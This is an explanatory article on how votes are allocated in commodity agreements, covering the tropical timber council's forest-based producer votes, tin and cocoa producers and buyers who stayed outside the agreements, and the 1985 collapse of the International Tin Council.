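Governments concluded tropical timber agreements in 1983, 1994 and 2006, and the last is still in force. The agreements' council runs the International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO) in Yokohama and votes on budgets, rules and forestry projects. The agreements have no price range, export quotas or buffer stock. As in other commodity agreements, producing countries hold 1,000 votes as a group, and so do consuming countries, but a timber producer gets votes for its forest as well as for the timber it sells.

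### How producers earn votes

The *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 1983* (1983) divided the producers' votes into three parts, and UNCTAD's *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* (2006) has the same division:

- Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America split 400 votes equally, and the producers in each region share its third equally.
- Another 300 votes follow each producer's share of all the producers' tropical forest.
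- The last 300 follow each producer's share of net timber exports by value, averaged over three years.

For a producer in a region with *m* producers, the formula is:

**votes = 400 ÷ 3*m* + 300 × share of forest + 300 × share of exports**

Africa now has 14 producing members, Latin America and the Caribbean 13, and Asia-Pacific 10. The equal part therefore gives 9.5 votes to each African member, 10.3 to each Latin American or Caribbean member, and 13.3 to each Asia-Pacific member. A new member reduces this part only for the other members in its region.

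African countries then pool their votes and divide them equally. For 2026–27 the region has 291 votes, which gives each of the 14 countries 20 and leaves 11 over. One extra vote goes to each of the 11 countries that would have had the most votes without pooling. Benin, Liberia and Togo therefore have 20 votes each, and the others have 21.

The treaty counts a country as a producer if it is a net exporter or has tropical forest. An earlier pact, the *Agreement establishing the International Tropical Timber Bureau*, had required both a forest resource and timber production.

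Producers' votes also helped decide when a treaty took effect. The 1994 agreement could not enter fully into force until 12 producing countries with at least 55 per cent of the producers' votes had joined. The 2006 agreement raised the required share of votes to 60 per cent. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia had 393 of the 1,000 producers' votes in its annex, so if all three had stayed out, nearly every other producer would have had to join. The agreement took effect in December 2011, almost six years after governments adopted it.

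### Peru and Thailand

Peru has a large forest and exports little timber, while Thailand has much less forest and exports far more. The International Tropical Timber Council (2026) gave Peru 27 votes for 2026–27 and Thailand 48. Its table lists only totals, so the breakdown below is a rough estimate. In FAO's 2020 figures, Peru had about 72 million hectares of forest and Thailand about 20 million, or roughly 5 and 1.4 per cent of the forest in all the producing members. The table below uses those shares to estimate forest votes and treats the remaining votes as export votes. The last row applies a trade-only formula that gives each of the 37 producers five basic votes and distributes the other 815 in proportion to exports.

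| Source of votes | Peru | Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share within the region | 10 | 13 |
| Forest (estimate) | 15 | 4 |
| Exports (remainder) | 2 | 31 |
| **Total, 2026–27** | **27** | **48** |
| Total under a trade-only formula | 10 | 89 |

Thailand has less than twice as many votes as Peru, but would have about nine times as many if votes were based on trade alone. The breakdown is approximate because FAO's figures include open woodland, which the treaty leaves out, but it does fit other countries. India, for example, has about as much forest as Peru, and the same method gives it 28 votes without any exports, which is the number it holds.

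Brazil gains most from the forest votes. It has about a third of the producing members' forest, which would account for about 100 of its 133 votes. A trade-only formula would cut its total by roughly half.

Because African countries' votes are pooled, most of the votes generated by one country's forest go to other African countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has the region's largest forest and would have about 35 votes without pooling, before counting any exports. With pooling, it has 21, one more than Togo, which has about a hundredth as much forest.

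### Why count forest at all

The treaties' aims suggest a reason for the formula, though the treaties do not explain it. The 1983 agreement aimed to expand the timber trade, secure a continuing supply, and encourage the conservation of tropical forests "and their genetic resources". The *International Tropical Timber Agreement (ITTA 1994)* (1994) added the aim of marketing timber from sustainably managed sources. Export figures measure current sales but are a poor guide to how much timber a country could sell later, or how much land the council's forestry policies might affect.

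A trade-only formula would have given few votes to countries that used most of their timber at home or had not yet opened their forests to logging. The council needed those countries as members to have much influence on conservation. The regional votes probably served a similar purpose by making membership worthwhile for small exporters. Large exporters with little forest, such as Thailand today, lose the most votes compared with a trade-only formula.

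Forest votes also cost countries money, whether or not they earn anything from the forest, because members' contributions to the administrative budget depend on their votes. The International Tropical Timber Council's *Approved Administrative Budget for the 2026 and 2027 Financial Biennium* (2025) sets the contribution for producers at about 3,300 dollars a vote in 2026. Peru's forest accounts for about 50,000 dollars of its annual bill of nearly 90,000, before discounts.

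ITTO's *Summary of Contributions for 2025* (2025) shows that on 20 October, 26 of the 37 producers, which together held 665 of the producers' 1,000 votes, still owed some or all of that year's contribution. Like the 1972 cocoa agreement, the 2006 treaty normally suspends a member's votes once its payment is seven months late. Brazil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the two countries with the most tropical forest, were both past that deadline. Brazil had not paid any of its 445,817 dollars for the year, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo owed more than 2.3 million dollars from earlier years.

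A week later, too few producers came to the council's session in Panama City for it to take decisions. It reached a quorum on the third day, when a lower threshold applied, by counting absent members that had authorised others to vote for them. Panama, with 13 votes of its own, represented ten other producers with 192 votes between them. Eight of the ten had owed money on 20 October.

### The consumers' formula

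Each consumer gets ten basic votes, and its remaining votes depend only on the volume of its net imports. The 1983 agreement averaged imports over three years, and the 2006 agreement averages them over five. With 38 consuming countries, the basic votes account for 380 of the consumers' 1,000 votes.

The 2006 agreement has no fixed vote cap, but no consumer's votes may rise by more than 5 per cent from one two-year budget period to the next. The other consumers share any excess according to their imports. China went from 320 votes in 2025 to 336 for 2026–27, and South Korea from 60 to 63. Both increases are exactly 5 per cent, so the limit almost certainly prevented larger ones.

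The timber treaties require a decision to have two thirds of the producers' votes, 60 per cent of the consumers' votes, and the support of at least half the members voting on each side. China's 336 votes would be enough to block a decision alone if the consumer threshold were also two thirds. At 60 per cent, China would need partners with at least 65 more votes, which Japan or the United States could supply.

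The limit on growth could become impossible to keep if a large consumer left. In January 2026 the United States government ordered a withdrawal from ITTO and other bodies (Federal Register, 2026). Once the United States leaves, the council must divide the country's 82 votes among the remaining consumers. Those consumers had 921 votes in 2025, and a 5 per cent increase for each would bring the total to only 967. Some would have to exceed the limit for the total to reach 1,000.

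### What counts as forest

Customs officers record timber exports, but no comparable records exist for standing forest. FAO publishes a global forest assessment about every five years, based largely on figures that governments report. The 1983 treaty used FAO's definition of "productive closed broadleaved forests". The 2006 treaty refers instead to "natural closed forests and forest plantations" in the tropics, and names no source for the figures.

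| Change of definition | Effect on votes |
|---|---|
| "Productive" removed | Forest counts even where law or terrain prevents logging |
| "Broadleaved" removed | Tropical pine forest counts |
| Plantations added | Planted timber counts the same as natural forest |

Under the old wording, a government that turned a productive forest into a national park could lose votes, because loggers could no longer use it. The new wording removes that penalty. Both versions cover only closed forest, where the trees form a dense canopy, so a country with a lot of open woodland gets no votes for it.

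A change of definition moves votes only if it affects countries unequally. Suppose a country with 5 per cent of the producers' forest adds a fifth to its reported area, while all other figures stay the same. Its share rises to 5.9 per cent, and it gains about three votes even though its forest has not grown. The extra votes would cost it nearly 10,000 dollars a year, which gives it some reason not to exaggerate its figures.

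The forest figures can also be old. The 2006 treaty specifies which years to use for exports and imports, but not for forest. The council distributed votes every year under the 1983 treaty and now does so every two years. If it relies on forest assessments made every five years, it could use the same figures in two or three successive distributions. A member that supplies no statistics faces no automatic penalty, as under the 2026 cocoa treaty.

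### Area, quality and clearance

A hectare of badly damaged forest counts as much as a well-managed one if it still meets the definition. This fits poorly with the organisation's aim of promoting sustainable management. But area is much easier to measure than the quality of management, and outsiders can compare a government's figure with satellite images. To grade forests, the council would need inspectors and agreed standards. The 2006 preamble affirms producers' sovereign right to use their own resources, and those that insist on this right might refuse to let foreign inspectors decide how many votes they get.

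That defence does not cover plantations. A country can clear natural forest, replant the land with timber trees and keep the same number of forest votes, even though much of the wildlife is gone. The council could count natural forest separately without judging how well countries manage it. But this would require amending the treaty, and countries with large plantations would lose votes.

A country that clears forest also loses few votes, even after the forest figures are updated. If a country with 5 per cent of the forest cleared a tenth of it, its forest votes would fall from 15 to between 13 and 14. Selling the timber could make up for this, since an increase of half a percentage point in the country's share of exports would add 1.5 votes while the sales remained in the three-year average. In Africa, pooling would spread the loss over 14 countries, and each would lose about a tenth of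 a vote.

To penalize clearance effectively, a formula would have to tie far more votes to forest, and those votes would have to be worth more. Few governments would change their land policy over one or two votes on ITTO's budget and projects. The forest votes are better suited to keeping the distribution of votes steady. Between 2025 and 2026–27, Malaysia fell from 61 votes to 45 and Vietnam rose from 24 to 37. Their forests can hardly have changed that much that quickly, so most of the movement probably came from exports. Under the trade-only formula, 815 votes would have depended on exports instead of 300, and Malaysia would have lost about 43 votes instead of 16 from the same change in trade.

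Members are now discussing a successor to the 2006 agreement. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–31 October 2025* (2025) says they have extended the existing agreement to December 2029. At the Panama City session, the executive director said that most members with large forests or large voluntary contributions wanted their votes to reflect those forests or contributions. The European Union questioned whether the interests of producers and consumers still differed enough to need separate categories, and the United Kingdom tentatively favoured a single or hybrid category. Japan and Malaysia wanted to keep both categories.

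With two categories, the council could give forest owners more of the producers' votes and donors more of the consumers' votes without either group taking votes from the other. In a single category, the two groups would compete for the same votes, and members would have to decide how many hectares of forest should earn as many votes as a million dollars in donations.

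## Large producers and buyers outside the agreements, 1956 to 1989

Every commodity council had 1,000 votes for exporting members and 1,000 for importing members, however much of the world's trade they covered. Before 1989 some of the largest producers and buyers of tin and cocoa stayed out of the agreements, as did some coffee importers. They had no votes and were not bound by quotas, but their purchases and sales affected the price that members were trying to control.

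### How much lay outside

| Agreement and date | Production or exports outside | Consumption or imports outside | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tin, 1956 | About 10% | About 50% | United States |
| Coffee, July 1963 | No comparable figure | Just under 20% | Various importers |
| Fifth tin, late 1970s | At least 11% | At least 8% | China, Brazil |
| Cocoa, early 1982 | 28% | 39% | Côte d'Ivoire, United States |
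| Sixth tin, July 1982 | 21% | 51% | Bolivia, United States, Soviet Union |

The Fifth Agreement had the widest membership of the tin agreements because the United States belonged to it. The row for that agreement covers only China and Brazil, which according to Witzig were the only substantial producers never to have belonged to a tin agreement. The row for the Sixth Agreement is the sum of the percentages in the United Nations' *Sixth International Tin Agreement* (1982) for countries that had not joined when the agreement began. That document's list of producers omits China and counts only net exports for Brazil, so the true share of production outside the agreement was higher.

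### Reasons for staying out

The United States stayed out of the first four tin agreements as a matter of general policy. Witzig reports that in the 1950s the United States held that markets worked best without interference. It made exceptions in the 1960s for wheat, coffee and sugar, but not for any mineral. In 1976 it notified the United Nations that it would apply the Fifth Agreement, only two days before that agreement began.

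The United States left the International Tin Agreement in 1982 after a dispute over export quotas and the size of the buffer stock. In the talks on the Sixth Agreement, the American delegation wanted to abolish quotas and build a stock of 70,000 tonnes, with compulsory contributions from both producers and consumers. Producers insisted on quotas and proposed a stock of 30,000 tonnes. The Americans then offered to accept quotas as a last resort in return for a larger stock. The final treaty kept the quotas and provided for a stock of about 50,000 tonnes.

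The two sides also disagreed about basic votes, but the talks stalled before the question was negotiated. In any case, vote weight was a poor reason for the United States to leave. If it had joined the consumers that put the Sixth Agreement into force, the earlier formula would have given it about 331 of their 1,000 votes, compared with 257 in 1979.

Brazil stayed out of the Fifth Agreement because it feared that export quotas would damage its young tin industry. It took part in the talks on the Sixth but did not join it either. There is little evidence that China stated a reason for staying out. China exported only 20 to 25 per cent of its tin, so it had less to gain from a higher export price than Malaysia or Bolivia did.

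Bolivia, the tin council's highest-cost producer, had long complained about the price. It hesitated for almost a year before joining the Fifth Agreement, and then repeatedly asked for a higher floor price. Those demands probably explain why it did not join the Sixth. If every listed producer had joined, Bolivia would have had about 154 votes, and even twice that many would have been too few to raise the floor.

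The United States, the largest cocoa importer, and Côte d'Ivoire, one of the largest exporters, rejected the same clause of the 1980 International Cocoa Agreement for opposite reasons. The agreement set a floor price of 110 US cents a pound. If the buffer stock bought 100,000 tonnes within twelve months without lifting the market price above the floor, the floor would fall to 106 cents, and it could later fall to 102. A French government bill, the Sénat's *Autorisant l'approbation de l'Accord international de 1980 sur le cacao* (1982), explains that the United States thought 110 cents too high and the reductions too small. Côte d'Ivoire objected to any automatic system that could lower the floor.

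Both countries had raised similar objections to the 1975 cocoa agreement. According to an earlier bill before the Sénat, the United States had proposed a simpler treaty that relied mainly on a buffer stock. Côte d'Ivoire thought the prices were too low and made its ratification conditional on talks about a higher minimum price. Côte d'Ivoire did join the 1986 agreement, so its absence was not a permanent policy.

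Coffee importers had a more direct reason to stay out, since they would have lost the discount that exporters often gave non-members. The discount is a likely motive, but few of these governments seem to have explained their decision publicly. When France was considering the 1983 coffee agreement, a report to its Sénat called sales outside the quota a "delicate problem".

In the documented cases, governments objected to the price range, the method of intervention or intervention in general. None gave its vote weight as the main reason for staying out. A different voting formula might have made membership more attractive, but it would not have settled whether cocoa's floor price should fall automatically.

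### How outsiders gain from a supported price

Suppose that the world produces 200,000 tonnes of a metal a year, of which members mine 140,000 and outsiders 60,000. At the price the council wants, buyers will take only 190,000 tonnes. The adjustment takes three steps:

1. Members cut their output by 10,000 tonnes, or 7 per cent, and the price holds.
2. Outsiders receive the same price without making any cut, so they open new mines and produce another 10,000 tonnes.
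3. Members must cut a further 10,000 tonnes to hold the price. They now produce 120,000 of the 190,000 tonnes, and their share has fallen from 70 to 63 per cent.

The fewer producers a council covers, the larger the cut each member has to make. If the cut is large enough, a member may do better by leaving.

The tin council faced the problem of non-member exports early. From December 1957 its members had to limit their exports, and by the end of 1958 they could ship a combined total of only 20,000 long tons a quarter. During 1958 the Soviet Union, then a non-member, exported large amounts of tin, most of it Chinese. Although the buffer stock had bought more than 23,000 tonnes, the London price fell below the floor in September. The council considered restricting imports from non-members, and the United States, also a non-member, refused the tin on the ground that it came from China. The council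 could not limit Soviet exports by vote, so it had to negotiate with the Soviet Union, which then agreed to sell less than 13,500 long tons to non-socialist countries.

### Brazilian tin

Brazil mined about 200 tonnes of tin in 1962 and about 7,000 in 1978. It used much of this at home, so the Sixth Agreement based its share on net exports and gave it only 1.23 per cent of the producers' total. That share represented about 2,200 tonnes, judging by the other producers' output in 1980.

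If all nine listed producers had joined, Brazil would have had about 17 of the producers' 1,000 votes. The council's initial export cut of 36 per cent would have reduced Brazil's 2,200 tonnes to about 1,400, although the tin agreements made some allowance for very small exporters. Outside the agreement, Brazil could export all the tin it could mine. It planned to multiply its output, so it had little reason to accept a quota based on its past exports in return for so few votes.

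In 1993 Brazil produced 26,000 tonnes of tin metal, about 12 per cent of the world total given in the Canadian Minerals Yearbook (1994). Its mine output had been falling for several years. UNCTAD noted that Bolivia, Malaysia and Thailand, which had dominated the industry for decades, lost ground to Brazil and China.

Figures that Bleiwas and colleagues compiled imply that the six producing members of the Sixth Agreement mined a falling share of the tin produced outside the centrally planned economies, from about 70 per cent in 1981 to about 58 per cent in 1984. Their share fell mainly because they cut production by a third, while other countries' combined recorded output stayed between about 50,000 and 60,000 tonnes. Growth in Brazil roughly made up for declines in other non-member countries.

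It is less clear how much of Brazil's growth came from the supported price. The price of tin more than halved after October 1985, when the council ran out of money, yet Rogers found that Brazilian output then rose "spectacularly". *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (Thoburn, 1994) describes Brazil as a dominant low-cost producer. Its better mines would probably have expanded without the agreement. But the high price made the early investment safer, and the quotas kept competitors with similar costs, such as some mines in Malaysia and Thailand, from expanding at the same time.

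Producers set up their own association in 1982, which began a new scheme to limit supply in 1987. Brazil attended only as an observer but agreed to follow the export quotas, and smuggling from Brazil was one of the scheme's main problems. China later joined the association and far exceeded its 1994 quota. Membership therefore helps only if a government can and will enforce the limits it accepts.

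Prest (1986), in *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, concluded that to survive, an agreement must set realistic prices and control a high proportion of production. The further the price rises above the costs of producers outside the agreement, the more they are likely to produce, and the harder it becomes for members to keep a high share.

### The American tin stockpile

Among the buyers, the United States could upset the market in a similar way by selling tin from the strategic stockpile it had built up for use in war. A surplus was expected under the First Tin Agreement, partly because the United States had announced that it would stop buying tin for the stockpile. It began selling tin from the stockpile in 1962.

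| Period | Sales from the American stockpile | What the council's buffer stock did |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–1968 | About 94,700 tonnes | Bought about 11,500 tonnes on balance |
| Mid-1973 to mid-1974 | Almost 40,700 tonnes | Sold about 20,000 tonnes |
| 1962–1989 | 183,706 tonnes | In operation until October 1985 |

American stockpile sales of tin came to more than a year's world production in total. Many of them helped to hold the price down when the council could not. When tin rose far above the ceiling in 1964 and 1965, the buffer stock had no tin left to sell, and American sales brought the price down. Witzig cites a computer simulation by the economists Smith and Schink in which the stockpile sales reduced the instability of producers' income by a third, while the tin agreement had only a minor effect.

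Producers objected that the United States was both the seller and the largest buyer, and could choose when to sell. In 1966 it agreed to limit its sales if they conflicted with the buffer stock's operations, and for some years it largely did. The Fifth Agreement required members to consult the council before selling from a stockpile and to avoid disrupting the market, but it did not let the council vote on the amount. During the talks on the Sixth Agreement, producers proposed that such sales require the council's approval, but the United States and other consumers opposed this.

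The dispute became serious while the United States was still a member. By 1982 the American stockpile held about 190,000 tons of tin, of which the law required only 42,500, according to Multinational Monitor's *Tin Producers and Buyers Battle on the International Market*. The surplus was several times larger than the buffer stock of either the Fifth or the Sixth Agreement. From July 1981 unidentified buyers, widely assumed to represent Malaysian mining firms, bought large amounts of tin and drove the New York price from 6.02 dollars a pound to nearly 7.70. In December the American government began offering its surplus for export as well as to domestic buyers. It sold 900 tons on 6 January 1982, and by early March the price was below 6.30 dollars.

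Malaysia accused the United States of breaking its promises and sabotaging the agreement. Malaysian mining employers blamed the sales for the closure of more than 150 small mines. But the price in March was still higher than before the secret buying began, so the sales mostly reversed a rise the buyers had caused. Producers had a better case against the earlier sales of 1981, which their representatives said took place in a weak market with a known surplus.

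The United States had more influence over the tin price through its stockpile than through its votes on the tin council, and it kept the stockpile when it left the council.

### Why the votes always add up to 1,000

When a large trader stays out, the members share the votes it would have held under the formula. For the Sixth Tin Agreement, the table compares two cases, one in which every country on the treaty's lists joins and one with only the countries that had joined by 1 July 1982. The calculation assumes that the agreement kept the earlier rule on basic votes, which allowed five per member, or three if there were 44 consumers.

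| Member | Share of listed output or consumption | Votes if all had joined | Votes among actual members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 35.2% | 341 | 441 |
| Thailand | 19.3% | 189 | 244 |
| Japan | 17.2% | 152 | 330 |
| European Community members together | 27.2% | 263 | 557 |

Malaysia gained 100 votes without mining any more tin, and Japan's votes more than doubled. The European Community's members, with about a quarter of listed consumption, held a majority of the consumers' votes. None of these increases gave the council more control over the market, because even a motion to restrict exports that won all 2,000 votes could bind producers with only 79 per cent of the listed output.

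In cocoa, too, the absence of some exporters left more votes for those that joined. Ghana had 26 per cent of the listed exports on the four-year average used in the 1980 treaty. It would have held about 240 votes if every exporter had joined. With Côte d'Ivoire and the smaller non-members left out, it would have qualified for more than 330, so the treaty's cap of 300 would have applied.

A council could account for countries outside the agreement by publishing its members' share of world trade beside the list of votes, or by multiplying each side's total votes by its share. On the treaty's figures, the second method would have given tin producers 790 votes in 1982 and consumers 490. Producers and consumers would no longer have had equal totals, but no result would have changed, because decisions needed a separate majority on each side. Requiring a minimum level of membership addresses the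 problem more directly.

### Thresholds for entry into force

Most of the treaties took effect only after governments with a stated share of trade had joined, so that members would not have to restrain their own sales while most of their competitors stayed free. The 1980 cocoa agreement required at least five exporters with 80 per cent of listed exports, and importers with 70 per cent of listed imports. The Sixth Tin Agreement could enter into force definitively once governments with 80 per cent of production and 80 per cent of consumption had joined, or provisionally with 65 per cent of each. Governments that had promised to apply the treaty but had not yet ratified it counted towards the lower figure.

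Under both treaties, if too few governments joined, the UN Secretary-General would call a meeting of those that had. They could then put the agreement into force among themselves, and no minimum applied at that stage.

| Agreement | Required | Members' share at or soon after the start |
|---|---|---|
| Cocoa, 1980: exports | 80% | 72% |
| Cocoa, 1980: imports | 70% | 61% |
| Sixth tin: production | 65% to begin provisionally | 79% |
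| Sixth tin: consumption | 65% to begin provisionally | 49% |

The cocoa agreement could not meet its export threshold without Côte d'Ivoire, which had 22.5 per cent of the listed exports. That figure, a four-year average, understated the country's importance. In 1978/79, the latest year listed, Côte d'Ivoire was the largest exporter, with 28 per cent. The members met in Geneva in June 1981 and started the agreement on 1 August. France had to persuade some hesitant European Community governments to take part.

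For tin, the United States had 26.9 per cent of listed consumption and the Soviet Union 9.1 per cent. Without them, the consumers could reach at most 64 per cent, one point short of the 65 per cent required. The governments that had joined met three times in June 1982 and put the treaty into force on 1 July. Several of them, including West Germany and Canada, joined provisionally without contributing to the buffer stock, so they could not vote on how it operated. The treaty limited this arrangement to twelve months unless the council extended it, but the agreement as a whole could remain provisional for as long as it lasted.

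Rogers noted that the absences also left the buffer stock smaller than the negotiators had planned. The members were thus trying to support the same price range with less money and a smaller share of the market. They could have lowered the range to match, but the treaty did not require it.

A strict threshold, by contrast, can let one large country block an agreement. The 80 per cent threshold for importers in the 1962 coffee agreement gave the United States a veto over the whole treaty, a far stronger power than the 400 votes it would hold afterwards. The tin and cocoa negotiators avoided such a veto by letting the willing governments go ahead, but they gave up the protection that the threshold was meant to provide.

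## The collapse of the International Tin Council, 1981 to 1990

The International Tin Council stopped supporting the price of tin on 24 October 1985 because it had run out of money. It owed about £900 million to banks and metal brokers, and its member governments refused to pay. Four years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that they did not have to.

### The rules of the Sixth Agreement

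Nigeria, Zaire and Switzerland joined after the agreement began in July 1982, which brought the council to six producers and about seventeen consumers. The table's estimates of their votes are based on the shares of production and consumption in the treaty's annexes. The council later revised those shares, so the actual votes differed a little.

| Producers | Votes | Consumers | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
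| Malaysia | 420 | Japan | 325 |
| Thailand | 232 | West Germany | 149 |
| Indonesia | 225 | United Kingdom | 113 |
| Australia | 75 | France | 108 |
| Zaire | 26 | Italy | 69 |
| Nigeria | 22 | All others | 236 |

The European Community's members had about 550 of the consumers' votes, and the Community could cast them together on matters within its powers. Under the text published by the United Nations, a decision needed a majority of the votes cast by producers and a majority of those cast by consumers, unless an article set a different rule.

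The ceiling price was 30 per cent above the floor, and the range between them had three equal parts. In the lowest part the buffer stock manager could buy tin. In the middle part he could act only if two thirds of the votes on each side authorised it. At the floor or below, he had to buy as long as he had funds, unless the council instructed him otherwise.

For the first time, consuming countries had to pay half the cost of the buffer stock. Governments were to finance 30,000 tonnes, and the council was to borrow the money for another 20,000. Because so many countries stayed out, members paid for only about 20,000 of their 30,000 tonnes, according to *Conduct Unbecoming*, Mallory's (1990) legal and economic history of the collapse.

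The new treaty also made borrowing easier by requiring only a majority on each side, rather than every producer's vote, for a loan against the stock's tin. Earlier treaties had stated that no country was liable for such loans without its consent, but the Sixth left that sentence out.

### Holding the price, 1981 to 1984

In October 1981 producers asked for a 20 per cent increase in the price range, and the council agreed to just under 7 per cent. It was a bad year for any increase, since the world used only 85 per cent as much tin as it produced. But secret buying that had begun in July was keeping the market price high. The Malaysian government admitted in 1986 that it had been the buyer and had lost millions of dollars.

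The buying ended early in 1982, and the buffer stock manager had to take over. That year he bought 51,665 tonnes, more than a quarter of annual world consumption. The council also restricted exports from April 1982. Smuggling and exports by non-members offset part of the cut, however, and consumption hardly recovered from the recession. Rogers calculated that from 1978 to 1983 the world produced about 110,000 tonnes more tin metal than it used.

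The floor stayed at 29.15 Malaysian ringgit a kilogram from 1982 until the collapse, as McFadden (1986) noted in *The Collapse of Tin*. But the council's manager bought mainly on the London Metal Exchange, in pounds, and the ringgit moved with the US dollar. As the dollar rose, the floor went from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985, so a given sum in pounds bought at least 30 per cent less tin.

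The strong dollar also helped the council by raising the value in pounds of the tin it already owned, so banks would lend more against that tin.

### Buying without cash

By 1982 the council had a great deal of tin and little cash. Rogers describes how the manager went on buying. Banks would lend 70 to 75 per cent of the value of tin that he pledged as security. He could spend the loan on more tin, pledge that as well, and borrow again. At 75 per cent, and ignoring interest, 100 tonnes of unpledged tin could grow to:

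**100 + 75 + 56 + 42 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 400 tonnes**

The council would then owe the banks the price of 300 tonnes. If the tin price fell by a quarter, the debt would equal the value of all the tin, and any further fall would leave the council unable to repay.

The treaty and the size of the membership limited the stock to 62,823 tonnes, so the manager also arranged for others to hold tin. In a deal known as a "special borrow", a broker acting for the council bought tin for cash and sold it forward, for delivery at a later date. The council paid the interest and a commission. The tin was off the market, but it belonged to the broker and did not count towards the limit.

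The treaty allowed forward deals due to be completed before the agreement ended, but did not limit their total. The council could have restricted them by a majority on each side. McFadden thought the treaty far too vague about such trading and contrasted it with the 1979 rubber agreement, which listed the kinds of contract its manager could use and required full monthly reports.

### March to October 1985

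By early 1985 the council's choices were to stop defending the floor, lower it, ask members for more money or tighten the export limits. Canada and some other consumers favoured a lower floor, but Malaysia opposed one. Producers did not want tighter limits, since Brazil and others outside the agreement could fill the gap. At the end of March the council compromised by leaving the floor unchanged but letting the manager operate below it.

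Then the pound recovered, and in April and May the London price of tin fell, reducing the value of the tin the council had pledged. Banks asked for more security, and brokers asked for larger deposits against possible losses. The manager could not meet all these demands, although he persuaded some brokers to accept smaller deposits.

He still looked powerful to other traders. Several had sold tin they did not own, expecting the price to drop before they had to deliver it. When delivery was due, he was almost the only person with metal to sell. McFadden reports that the extra charge for getting tin a day sooner reached £800 a tonne, until the exchange halted trading and limited the charge to £90.

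On 20 September the manager asked members to pay for financing the stock. Several producers had already agreed to work out a plan to contribute £60 million, and in October one of them offered to pay early, but the money never came. The banks froze the council's credit. On the morning of 24 October the manager telephoned the London Metal Exchange to say he had no more funds. The exchange suspended trading in tin, and the Kuala Lumpur market did the same.

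### What the council owed

A confidential auditors' report reached London's banks and brokers in early December. Mallory gives its main figures for the day of the collapse:

| | 24 October 1985 |
|---|---|
| Gross liabilities | £897 million |
| Tin in the council's own name | 52,540 tonnes |
| Tin in the names of banks and brokers | 26,845 tonnes |
| Tin the council had agreed to buy later | 63,504 tonnes |

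The council owed about a third of the £897 million to sixteen banks and other financial institutions, and the rest to brokers. Rogers puts the debts at just over £300 million, which is close to the banks' share alone. The tin in the first two lines totals 79,385 tonnes, well above the limit of 62,823 tonnes.

The gross figure overstates the loss because the council also had tin to sell. After adjusting for contracts that already had a price, about 120,800 tonnes needed a buyer, equal to eight months of world consumption. The next table compares the value of that tin with the £897 million. The comparison is rough because the tonnage and the debts may not cover exactly the same contracts.

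| Price per tonne | Value of the tin | Compared with £897 million |
|---|---|---|
| £8,330 (23 October 1985) | £1,006 million | £109 million more |
| £6,250 (8 March 1986) | £755 million | £142 million less |
| £4,000 (mid-March 1986) | £483 million | £414 million less |

On these figures, the council could pay its debts only if tin sold for more than about £7,400 a tonne. It looked solvent at the price it was supporting, but nobody could have sold eight months' supply at that price.

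### The rescue that failed

The banks first offered to wait a year for repayment, and then to lend the council another £550 million, if governments guaranteed its debts. Britain said it would pay its share and urged other governments to do the same. West Germany preferred a lower tin price to a rescue. The council turned the banks down in December. Most members thought the plan was too expensive and feared that a guarantee would amount to admitting liability.

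The creditors then proposed a new company, nicknamed Newco, that would take over the tin and sell it over three years. Governments would put in £200 million, brokers £50 million and banks £20 million. As investors in a company, governments could limit their losses without accepting the council's debts. By late February 1986 negotiators for both sides had a provisional deal.

Indonesia and Thailand rejected the plan on 6 March. Indonesia objected that its £15 million share was more than it stood to gain. According to McFadden, both governments saw the plan mainly as a way to compensate banks and brokers and did not want to spend foreign exchange on it.

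Two days later the London Metal Exchange settled all outstanding contracts at £6,250 a tonne, and within two weeks tin was selling for less than £4,000. One broker had gone bankrupt, and six others withdrew from the exchange's trading floor. In 1986 Malaysia closed 30 per cent of its mines and lost 5,000 jobs, and Thailand closed 40 per cent and lost 8,500. Bolivia had refused to join the agreement, but its tin exports lost almost half their value that year.

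### Who could block a change

Mallory lists the voting system among the fundamental causes of the collapse. He says that changing the floor price required two thirds of the votes on each side, so Malaysia alone could block a change. But the Sixth Agreement's article on prices sets no special majority, so the general rule of a simple majority on each side applied.

| Decision | Votes needed on each side | Producers able to block it |
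|---|---|---|
| Lower the floor | Majority | Malaysia with Thailand or Indonesia |
| Suspend buying at the floor | Majority | Malaysia with Thailand or Indonesia |
| Approve a loan against tin | Majority | Malaysia with Thailand or Indonesia |
| Call in unpaid contributions to the normal stock | Majority | Malaysia with Thailand or Indonesia |
| Make other arrangements to raise money | Two thirds | Malaysia alone, or Thailand with Indonesia |

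The other five producers had about 580 votes between them and could have outvoted Malaysia, which had 420. But if either Thailand or Indonesia had abstained, Malaysia would have had more votes than the remaining four combined. Among consumers, the Community's members could block a cut if they voted together.

As under the earlier tin agreements, the old floor stayed in force when members could not agree, so the manager had to keep buying. The council's executive chairman could suspend purchases between sessions, and had a separate power to do so when exchange rates moved. But if the council met and reached no decision, buying resumed. Even a council-approved suspension lapsed unless members renewed it at least every six weeks. Producers with half the votes on the producer side could therefore restart the buying by refusing to agree.

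This made inaction easy, but the most damaging decision, the October 1981 increase in the floor price, passed with the required majorities of both producers' and consumers' votes. The council then bought more than 50,000 tonnes at or near the new floor. After that, lowering the floor would have reduced the value of the council's own tin. With the 79,385 tonnes it controlled by the end, every £1,000 off the price per tonne would have meant a loss of £79 million, and the banks would have asked for more security. The best time to lower the floor was therefore before the purchases of 1982.

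### Votes without bills

The council could raise little money by voting. It could call in the government contributions fixed by the treaty, but while the agreement was only provisionally in force, no member had to pay more than 125 per cent of the amount implied by its share in the annexes. Two thirds of both the producers' and the consumers' votes could approve other ways of raising funds, but the article that allowed this did not clearly oblige a government that had voted against them to pay. Indonesia and Thailand together had about 457 producers' votes, too few to defeat a motion that needed a simple majority, but they could still stop the rescue because it depended on their money.

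Members could approve loans without asking any government for money. A request for cash would have forced each finance ministry to decide whether the price floor was worth defending. By borrowing against tin, the council postponed that decision for about three years, and the price it supported in the meantime kept open mines that later closed.

Each country's votes roughly matched its ordinary contributions, since both depended on its share of production or consumption, but neither reflected how much it stood to lose in a collapse. Britain had about 6 per cent of the votes because it used little tin, but it was home to the London Metal Exchange, many of the creditors and the Cornish tin mines. In February 1986 it offered £50 million towards the rescue. If governments had divided the £200 million for Newco by votes, Britain's share would have been about £11 million and Indonesia's about £22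 million, more than the £15 million that Indonesia refused to pay.

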